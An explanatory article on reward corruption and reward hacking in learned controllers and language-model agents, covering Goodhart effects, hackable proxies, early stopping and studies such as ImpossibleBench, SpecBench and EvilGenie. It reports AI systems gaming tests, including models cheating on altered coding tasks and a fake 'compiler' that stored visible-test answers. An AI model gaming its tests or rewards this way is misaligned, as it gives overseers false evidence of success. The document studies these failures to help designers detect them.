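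In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If corruption there makes the reward look high, the agent has no other evidence to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore study "decoupled" learning, in which the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states. For example, a person might review a recording of what the agent did, away from the sensor that the agent had disturbed.

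Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and rewards are either 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1, since either observation might be false. Now suppose the agent can check both rewards from each state, and both states give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Either answer could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

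More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states of any kind. With more than 2q states, a majority vote always gives the right answer, because at most q of the votes can be wrong. If at most one source is corrupt, three sources are enough. The shop's router might compare its own record with a test purchase made from outside the network and with the payment company's list of completed sales.

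The vote works only if the sources fail independently. At Slack, the dashboards and the provisioning service depended on the same overloaded hub, so three reports sent through it would have been little more reliable than one. The sources can also share a mistake about what to measure. If all three count an error page as a successful response, the vote will accept the wrong result.

### Records that misstate what an action did

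Some agents learn a model of how their system responds to actions and use it to plan. A fault can corrupt this model even if the reward formula is correct. The agent trains the model on transitions, each of which records the system's state, the agent's action and the state that followed. If the recorded action differs from the one carried out, the agent learns the wrong effect for the recorded action.

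Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, encountered this problem in an occupied house in Indiana. Their learned agent controlled a heat pump from 23 January to 23 February 2025. Every hour it planned how much power to use for heating, and every night it updated its model of the house. It could control the power only indirectly, by sending the thermostat a target temperature rounded to the nearest half degree.

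The agent measured the temperature of the air returning to the heating system, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often reached its target early and stopped the heating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent plans an hour of heating that should warm the house by 1°C, but the thermostat stops it after half an hour, when the house has warmed by only 0.5°C. If the training record contains the planned hour, the heat pump looks half as powerful as it is, even if both sensors work correctly.

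Mulayim and colleagues report that this mismatch biased the agent's training data and that actual energy use fell below what the agent had planned. Some of the learned values also became physically implausible. The value for how much sunshine warms the house turned negative, as if sunshine cooled it. The mismatch may have contributed, but the data also lacked variety because the agent never experimented to learn more, and the trial can't separate these two possible causes.

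After an adjustment for the weather, the agent still used about 21% less energy than the ordinary thermostat settings, though the uncertainty was large (roughly 3% to 38%). Part of this saving came from keeping the house cooler, and the saving was about 8% after also adjusting for indoor temperature. The occupants reported discomfort three times. So the agent was still useful despite the biased records, at least over one month and with a simple physical model that limited what it could learn.

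Lost commands create a similar error. Failures in outside software or in the measurement system interrupted the agent five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a command never reaches the thermostat but is logged as carried out, the agent learns from an action that never took place. A controller with a fixed model, like the one they had tested earlier in the same house, would miss the command but would not learn from the false record. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the record for training.

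A learned simulator can turn records into false experience on a larger scale. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hotels in which a learned agent chooses how far to open the chilled-water valves that cool the air. The agent has so far run only in shadow mode, logging its choices without carrying them out. It has done this for 104 cooling units in one hotel since September 2026.

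The first version of the agent could not experiment in the hotel, and no physics simulator was available, so the developers built a simulator from the building's records. To predict the result of an action, the simulator looked up the seven most similar past moments. But an older controller had chosen the actions in those records, and it opened the valves when rooms were hot. On some units, the simulator therefore linked open valves with hot rooms instead of predicting that opening a valve would cool the room.

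Suppose that on sunny afternoons a room would warm by 1°C an hour with its cooling valve nearly closed, and the old controller opens the valve enough to halve this. At night the controller keeps the valve nearly closed and the temperature stays level. The records then show the room warming when the valve is open and staying level when it is nearly closed. They include no sunny afternoon with the valve nearly closed, so they don't reveal that opening it cools the room. A simulator built from these records without accounting for the sun will predict that opening the valve heats the room, and an agent trained in it will learn to close the valve when the room gets hot.

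The simulator also made errors in predicting energy use. Opening a valve should normally use more energy, but on 26 of 45 units the simulated valve position and energy use moved in opposite directions. The overall correlation between them was −0.19, compared with 0.65 to 0.97 in the original records. An agent trained on those units could have learned that opening the valve saves energy. Ali and colleagues corrected this by forcing the relationship to be positive, which also cut the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth of its previous level. On most units, the valve had no effect on the simulated temperature. In one training run, the agent's reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulator did not respond to its actions.

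A correct reward formula would not have solved this, because the agent would have applied it to imaginary results. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) makes the same point with a simple shooting game. A learned simulator of the game sometimes produces pictures that could never appear in the real game, such as a half-formed explosion. A reward function can be perfect for every real picture and still give an arbitrary score to an impossible one. In Talvitie's experiments, planning with a flawed simulator could fail catastrophically when it used the "perfect" reward function, but could give good results when it used rewards learned for the simulator's mistaken pictures.

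Ali and colleagues dropped the simulator in their second version, which trains each night on the building's recorded transitions. The transitions show what followed each valve setting in the real building, but they still cover mainly the old controller's actions. The developers also found that several choices materially changed their results, including filling short gaps in the data with the median instead of zero.

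### Broken runs in language-model training

Developers train language models as agents by having them attempt tasks such as repairing software. Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A program typically tests the result and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the sandbox crashes or loses its connection before the model finishes, the developer has to decide what reward, if any, the run should receive.

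*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper on training software agents, uses a formula that scores a repair if the agent successfully submits one and gives 0 otherwise. Under this formula alone, the reward is 0 whether a crash prevents submission or the model gives up. The paper also excludes some tasks with known environment problems.

When a crash gives one run a reward of zero, it also affects the other runs of the same task. A common training method has the model attempt a task several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did in that run. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and four of eight attempts would succeed. The average is 0.5, so each success scores +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the sandbox crashes during two of the successful attempts and both receive 0, the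 average falls to 0.25. The two crashed runs now score −0.25, so training discourages work that would have solved the task, while the other two successes score +0.75.

*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a way to avoid this. The developers record why each run failed and exclude, or mask, runs that ended because the environment crashed. If more than half the group is still valid, they repeat some of the valid runs to fill the gaps. Otherwise, they discard the whole group. In the example, six of the eight runs would remain, and the crashed runs would not affect the model. *ClawGym II* (2026) also discards runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as a failure to start. It describes a subtler fault in which the software that reads the model's output sometimes cut a correct command short. The developers fixed this by reading the output only once it was complete.

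These faults are common enough to matter. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) attributes 56% of the software failures in its reinforcement learning to the system that generates the model's text, and 36% to sandboxes and the tools the model calls. These are shares of the failures, not of all runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which covers testing rather than training, reports that infrastructure errors affected roughly 27% of the trials in its analysis of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line. The developers excluded these trials. They did grade runs that reached the time limit, using whatever the agent had completed, and 11.8% of those passed. Automatically scoring every timeout as a failure would have misgraded these passing runs.

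But masking every run without an answer, whatever the cause, would hide some of the model's own failures. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tested language models on managing a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna. The test treated each failed call as an order of zero goods and logged it as a rule violation, which made the models' orders look more erratic than they were. Luna's failures came from a limit on requests per minute and disappeared once the test stayed within the limit. But seven of DeepSeek's calls failed again in the second round because the model used its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. A developer training that model would presumably want to discourage this.

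Masking can also let bad habits persist. If a model tends to crash its sandbox by starting too many programs, and the developer masks every crash, training never discourages the habit. Training still discourages ordinary failures, so crashes could become relatively more common. Large or difficult tasks may also cause more crashes, in which case masking would remove some of the most useful training examples.

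Broken environments can produce false successes as well. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that if the only check is whether a command finished without an error, an environment can be approved without ever running the intended tests. The team accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests are found and repeated runs give the same results. It also strengthened its sandboxes to reduce reward corruption. The robot-arm experiment suggests that false successes of this kind may deserve more attention than crashes that score zero.

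An agent can confuse the same causes when it judges other systems. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that designs and runs machine-learning experiments. The agent mistook brief infrastructure problems for unstable training and abandoned some promising candidates too early. The developers changed its retry procedure to tell the two apart.

Good records can also rule out a fault. *LEGO-RL* (2026) analyses a training run in which a coding agent's average reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in 29 steps. Its reward on separate test tasks also fell, from 0.230 to 0.014, which made a simple scoring error unlikely. The developers counted sandbox setup failures separately, and these never exceeded 1.6% of attempts after learning broke down, too few to explain the fall. The agent had stopped using its tools and was writing commands as ordinary text, where they had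 no effect.

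## Why optimising a proxy widens the gap

A proxy can fail even when every sensor works, as in the boat race. Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlated with the intended objective in the behaviour they had seen. Training then searches for behaviour that scores higher on the proxy than anything they had seen, and the correlation may not hold for that behaviour.

### A proxy that works on ordinary behaviour

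*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a text generator that has three possible answers to a question. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a score for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Irrelevant score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
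| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives its highest reward to C, which has the lowest quality. It still looks reliable on the generator's ordinary output, because it ranks A above B and C hardly ever appears. The correlation between proxy reward and quality on that output is about 0.88. A generator that fully maximises the proxy will produce C every time, and its average quality will fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

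A little optimisation would have helped. One simple method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward:

| Answers generated | Average proxy reward of the answer kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four answers to choose from, the method mostly replaces B with A. With a hundred answers, C appears at least once 87% of the time, and the method always picks it when it does. The proxy reward rises as the number of answers grows, so someone who watched only that reward would see steady progress.

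*Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a baseline policy visits. Under this definition, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations the baseline policy never reaches, and training often leads the agent into those situations.

Some flawed proxies are harmless. If the reward is minus the response time and the timer adds 50 milliseconds to every reading, every reward is wrong but the ranking of policies is unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about constant errors. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover as the proxy was optimised. True performance can also stay flat. In a case the paper cites from Wahi (2026), a prompt change raised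 the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% through copied wording, but did not make the model more precise at identifying defects.

Rare, large errors matter most. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and considers selection that keeps a smaller and smaller top slice by proxy score. If extreme errors are more common than extremely good results, the top slice consists mostly of cases with large errors, such as answer C. Selecting harder then stops helping, and it does harm if the extreme errors are common enough.

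### The definition of a hackable proxy

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could rule out this kind of failure in advance. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A true reward and a proxy are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

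In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both measures, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 by the owner's values. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the owner's ranking of these two policies.

A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth only 1 point, too little to reverse the ranking of any two sets of rooms. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house on one day in six and does nothing on the others. On average, this earns 0.33 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy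 but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse option higher.

The paper's main result is that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's summary for a general technical audience, explains the idea behind the proof. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy must be best by both and another must be worst by both. For the robot, these are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. Mixing them in different proportions gives a scale from 0 to 1, and every other policy has a position on this scale under each reward. "Kitchen only" is at 1/3 for the owner, since it is worth 1 point out of 3, but at 0 on the proxy. Any mixture between those points, such as cleaning everything one day in six and nothing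 on the others, is worse than "kitchen only" for the owner and better on the proxy. This can be avoided only if each policy has the same position under both rewards, in which case they rank all policies identically.

This argument covers policies that can use their own history, and the paper proves the same result for policies that act only on the current state. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. Skalse doubts that this helps much in practice, since the proxy can be a slightly altered copy of the true reward.

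Training on a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference. One of the two may be an excellent policy that scores badly on the proxy, and training is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem means that almost no proxy is guaranteed to prevent hacking, but it does not estimate how often hacking happens or how much harm it does.

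### The path of an optimised policy

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true return often rises before it falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If these frequencies are coordinates, each policy is a point, and all the possible policies together fill a solid shape with flat faces and sharp corners. The expected return is each frequency multiplied by its reward, added up:

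J = η · R

where η is the list of frequencies and R the list of rewards. A reward function therefore defines a direction through the shape, and training moves the policy in that direction as far as the shape allows. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much they disagree.

Suppose a server has ten time slots and can use each one for a quick request (a page view) or a slow request (a purchase), or leave it idle. The proxy gives 2 points for a quick request and 1 for a slow one, but the owner values a quick request at 1 point and a slow one at 2.

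| Stage of training | Quick | Slow | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle slots left | 8 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| No slow requests left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first, training fills idle slots with quick requests. Each one adds 2 points to the proxy return and 1 to the true return. When the idle slots run out, the policy reaches a face of the shape and has to change direction. It can now raise the proxy return only by replacing purchases with page views. Each replacement adds 1 point to the proxy return and takes 1 from the true return.

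The angle between the two rewards here is 60°. Whenever the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the shape, the true return rises at first. The path turns each time it meets a new face, and after any turn the true return may start to fall. A smaller angle makes this less likely. The proxy return also rises more slowly after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues show that the more slowly it rises, the more likely the true return is to fall.

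One study tested how often the true return rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy, using small artificial environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems. It generated random pairs of reward functions and blended each pair to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, so this percentage is not an estimate for real systems, but it does show that the pattern can occur without an unusual environment or a carefully built trap.

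### Stopping early and what it costs

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer first needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy return ÷ distance between the old and new policies < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

Distance is the straight-line distance between two points in the shape, and size is the length of the proxy's arrow within the shape. For the server, the size is about 1.41, so a limit of 60° gives a threshold of 1.22. While training fills idle slots, the gain per unit of distance is 1.41, and training continues. When it starts replacing purchases, the gain drops to 0.71, and training stops. The server is left with eight quick requests and two slow ones, the policy with the highest true return on this path. That policy is worth 12 to the owner. Ten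 slow requests would have been worth 20, but that policy is not on the path.

The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle limit could start to fall, even if the actual one would not. If the owner's true reward had matched the proxy, with page views worth 2 and purchases worth 1, the rule would still have stopped training at the same place and lost 2 points out of a possible 20. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

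It also depends on an angle that the designer may have no good way to know. If the server's owner believed that the angle was at most 25°, the threshold would be 0.60 and training would continue until the server handled no purchases. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. The designer then needs some direct measurements of the intended objective, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy.

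### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied proxies closer to those an engineer might choose. They used four simulators:

- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among many that behave like human drivers. It sees the position and speed of its own cars and their neighbours, and sets its cars' acceleration.
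- In the epidemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent sees test results each day and tightens, relaxes or keeps the restrictions on social contact.
- In the insulin simulator, the agent gets a noisy glucose reading from a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and chooses a dose.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

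They wrote a true reward for each simulator and then nine flawed versions of three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong importance. For the online shop, it might penalise missed targets too lightly. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, which could be processor load in place of response time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in only part of the system, and might time only the home page.

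The main experiment trained agents on each proxy using neural networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
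| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Rewards surviving without shooting, in place of points | Ontological | No | – |
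| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell sharply at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller agents would not have predicted them. They propose detecting such policies automatically. True reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones, but nine proxies are too few to show that one type is safer.

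The experiments also varied three kinds of capability besides network size. Longer training on the misweighted Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused this problem. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. In the epidemic, testing more of the population gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections, but the true reward fell slightly. Better measurements therefore don't fix a bad reward, and may help an agent exploit it.

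It is debatable whether some of these agents did badly. In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. A doctor might well prefer the larger network. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a crisis.

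### How stopping a car raises the average speed

The clearest failure came from the traffic proxy that replaced commute time with average speed. The agent controls some of the cars merging from a ramp onto a highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. The average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, no longer had to slow down.

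Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with two kilometres to go. If the two cars merge, everyone travels at 20 metres a second and arrives in 100 seconds. If they stop, the other 18 travel at 25 metres a second and arrive in 80 seconds, and the average speed rises from 20 to 22.5. But if the simulation runs for 600 seconds and the two cars never arrive, the average travel time rises too, from 100 seconds to at least 132. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, because its speed can't go below zero, but its travel time grows for as long as it waits. This difference hardly matters in ordinary traffic, because few cars stop for long.

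Pan and colleagues found that all their proxies except speed correlated positively with the true reward, even when hacking occurred. By their measurements, taken from agents at the very start of training and at their highest proxy reward, speed is therefore a poor example of a good proxy that fails under optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* later measured the same kind of proxy under a model of typical human driving and found a clear positive correlation. So whether average speed looks like a good proxy depends on whose driving the designer looks at.

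*Correlated Proxies* also compared the true reward of three kinds of policy in these simulators. Values closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Baseline policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy gave a much worse result than leaving the baseline policy alone. The insulin result is also easier to accept as a failure here than in Pan and colleagues' version, because the true reward and the proxy have roughly swapped roles. Here the true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin.

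Correcting a proxy may not fix the problem permanently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents on repaired proxies for the same three tasks, and they performed nearly as well as possible. But when training on the insulin task continued for much longer than during the repair, performance got worse again. The paper advises training a new policy for about as long as the repair took.

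### What the simulations can show about deployed controllers

These experiments show that a learned controller can fail badly without any fault in its sensors. The failure was visible because the researchers wrote the true reward and could calculate it for every policy. The owner of a deployed controller often can't calculate the true reward, and might see only the rising proxy.

Pan and colleagues built their proxies to be flawed, so their five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real designs fail. Their agents could also practise without consequences. A controller that learns on a live system gets far less experience, and someone would probably notice a car that never left the ramp. A controller that trains in a simulator before release has neither safeguard, and may also exploit mistakes in the simulator. Some of the Riverraid agents found a bug that held the plane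 still at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

The sudden drops appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so the risk comes when an engineer replaces a controller with a more capable one. The drops are not evidence that a fixed controller will one day change its behaviour. If the shop's owner gives the autoscaler a larger network, finer control over the number of servers or a longer training run, good results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one, and the owner should measure completed sales again before relying on it.

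### Whether more capable agents hack more

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to worsen as developers used more resources, unless the developers took countermeasures. A theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), goes further. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has put an astronomical amount of information about the true objective into the proxy. Under a further condition, it also proves that for any amount of such information, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than the status quo. These results cover only the extremes, not what happens as an ordinary agent becomes somewhat more capable.

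In recent experiments with language models, the gap widened within a single training run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with deliberate loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compared as equal to any correct answer. The pass rate on these tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests, it peaked at 0.49 after about 100 steps and then fell to 0.12.

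Comparisons between models of different sizes give mixed results. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that strongly favoured refusing. The share of hacked responses fell from 42.6% in the smallest model to 18.3% in the largest. But an AI judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning. When the reward also checked the answer, that figure fell to 26.4% and the average response improved.

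*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that more capable models generally cheated more. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 54% of one set of the altered tasks. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

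*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. The gap is an imperfect measure of hacking, because an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together also has a gap. At least some of the gap came from deliberate hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

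A likely reason for the disagreement is that capability helps an agent both to find loopholes and to do the task properly. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes every visible test, so an agent that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent can't pass honestly, and on the simulated highway, merging properly scores lower than stopping on the ramp, so extra capability is more likely to produce hacking in those cases. The results from Yao and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because larger models hacked less even though the reward favoured refusing.

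Task difficulty matters for the same reason. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles with built-in loopholes, and most of the models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time across models from several companies, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. They caution that their set of problems is fixed, so the hacking may only have moved to harder tasks.

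It helps designers to ask whether the best honest policy also gets the best proxy score. In the online shop it didn't, because the SLO counted quick error pages as successes and two overloaded servers therefore outscored fifteen working ones. A more capable learner would be more likely to find the two-server policy, and being better at running the shop properly would give it no reason to prefer the fifteen-server one.

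## What tests with late, noisy or shifted data show

After more than a decade of research on learned controllers for cloud services, large production systems still rely mostly on hand-tuned rules. The usual explanation is that learned controllers handle the late and noisy telemetry of real systems badly. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) checked whether the published evidence supports this. Most of their predictions that learned controllers would lose to hand-written rules were wrong, but they consider this only weak evidence for learned controllers.

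### Nine predictions about three systems

Khilji and colleagues at TU Wien reran three well-known systems in simulation. DeepRM chooses which waiting jobs to start on a shared group of machines. Decima schedules jobs whose steps depend on one another. The Rossi autoscaler, named after the first author of the 2019 paper that introduced it, changes the number and size of the programs that serve requests and keeps learning while it runs. The researchers compared each system with at least one hand-written controller from its released code.

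The researchers made conditions worse in three ways. They delivered readings late, using a 10-second delay for the Rossi autoscaler based on telemetry from Google's clusters. They made the workload heavy-tailed, so that a few jobs or requests took far longer than the rest. They also added adversarial noise, small changes to the readings calculated to push the policy towards a different action. The late readings and heavy-tailed workload applied to both controllers, but the noise applied only to the learned one.

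The researchers predicted that the learned controller would do worse than the rule for each system and each kind of disturbance. They wrote down the nine predictions and the statistical tests before running any disturbed simulations. Each test used 30 pairs of runs, with the same workload for both controllers in a pair. The table gives the learned controller's average lead, so a negative number means the rule did better.

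| System and measure | Undisturbed | Late readings | Heavy-tailed work | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM (how many times longer jobs take than they need) | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima (average time to finish a job) | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Rossi (cost) | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held were both about the Rossi autoscaler, which performed worse than its baseline rule even without disturbances. Heavy-tailed work and noise widened the gap.

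The noise changed the learned controllers' decisions, including DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of the states checked, but DeepRM's lead hardly changed. This may be because many of its actions are nearly equally good, so picking a different one does little harm. Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the number of available actions from ten to three. The noise did no more damage than before, which counts against the explanation, and they have no other.

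### The Rossi autoscaler against a production-style rule

The largest result in the Rossi tests was a lead of 965 cost units when readings arrived late, mainly because the rule used for comparison was weak. That rule adds servers above one load threshold and removes them below another, with no stabilizing mechanism.

An invented example shows how late readings can make such a rule fail. A service can run between 1 and 10 servers and has enough work to keep two and a half fully busy. Each second, the rule adds a server if load is above 60% and removes one if load is below 40%. With four servers, load is 62.5%, so the rule adds a fifth, load falls to 50%, and the rule stops. If readings arrive 10 seconds late, the rule keeps receiving 62.5% for another 10 seconds after adding the fifth server, and it adds more until it reaches the limit of ten. The low readings then arrive, also late, and the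 rule removes servers until only one is left, with two and a half times the work it can do. Then the cycle repeats. In the simulation, the threshold rule swung between its limits in much the same way and repeatedly overloaded the service about threefold.

Khilji and colleagues then wrote a controller to match the Kubernetes autoscaler, with its proportional formula, its 10% tolerance and its five-minute wait before removing servers. They left the Rossi autoscaler, the workloads and the cost formula unchanged.

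| Condition | Rossi's lead over the threshold rule | Rossi's lead over the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings 10 seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed work | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Adversarial noise | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The Rossi autoscaler's lead under lag fell from 965 to 23, and the Kubernetes-style rule won in all other conditions. The result under lag also depends on how an operator configures that rule. Across eight combinations of the rule's target load and waiting time, the Rossi autoscaler won under lag in three, by at most 62 units, and lost in the other five.

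Subtracting one column from the other shows that the threshold rule's cost was about 54 units lower than the Kubernetes-style rule's in every condition except lag, where it was about 942 units higher. This suggests that the threshold rule was a decent controller most of the time. A comparison on healthy telemetry would have favoured it, and an operator who relied on that comparison would have discovered the problem only when data first arrived late.

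The result under lag also depends on whether the Rossi autoscaler is still learning. When Khilji and colleagues froze its policy, its cost in undisturbed conditions was 608.9 units instead of 204.1, and under lag its cost was 233.7 units higher than the threshold rule's. Freezing a policy prevents it from learning bad behavior during a fault, as with the shop's crashed timer, but here freezing would have removed the advantage that the test seemed to show.

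### DeepRM and Decima under lag

The simulator's handling of impossible actions also accounts for much of DeepRM's lead over the packing rule under lag. When old readings led the rule to choose an action that was no longer possible, as happened in 68.6% of steps, the simulator did nothing. Letting the simulator start the first job that fitted cut DeepRM's lead by about 63%, but DeepRM still beat the rule by a clear margin.

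Decima's advantage over a simple rule depended on the amount of lag. At one lag setting, Decima won all 30 pairs of runs, by 24% to 40%, against a rule that divides the machines among jobs and never reassigns them. At a quarter of that setting, the rule won 24 of the 30 pairs and was faster on average. Khilji and colleagues had committed in advance to reporting any such reversal. They found no error in how they had generated the delays, and they no longer claim that Decima's result holds across different amounts of lag.

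They also tried a second rule, which favours the job with the least work remaining, and Decima beat it in every condition. It is doubtful that this rule is a stronger opponent than the fixed division, as they claim, because Decima's lead over it was larger in all three disturbed conditions. Under lag, for example, Decima led the second rule by 1.8 million and the fixed division by about 716,000. The best-known claim for Decima is a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a real cluster of 25 machines. The released code includes neither that cluster nor the best of those rules, so nobody can use it to check the claim.

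DeepRM and Decima provide some evidence that late data doesn't always hurt a learned controller more than a rule-based one. They provide much less evidence about whether an operator should switch to a learned controller, because neither was tested against a controller that operators are known to use.

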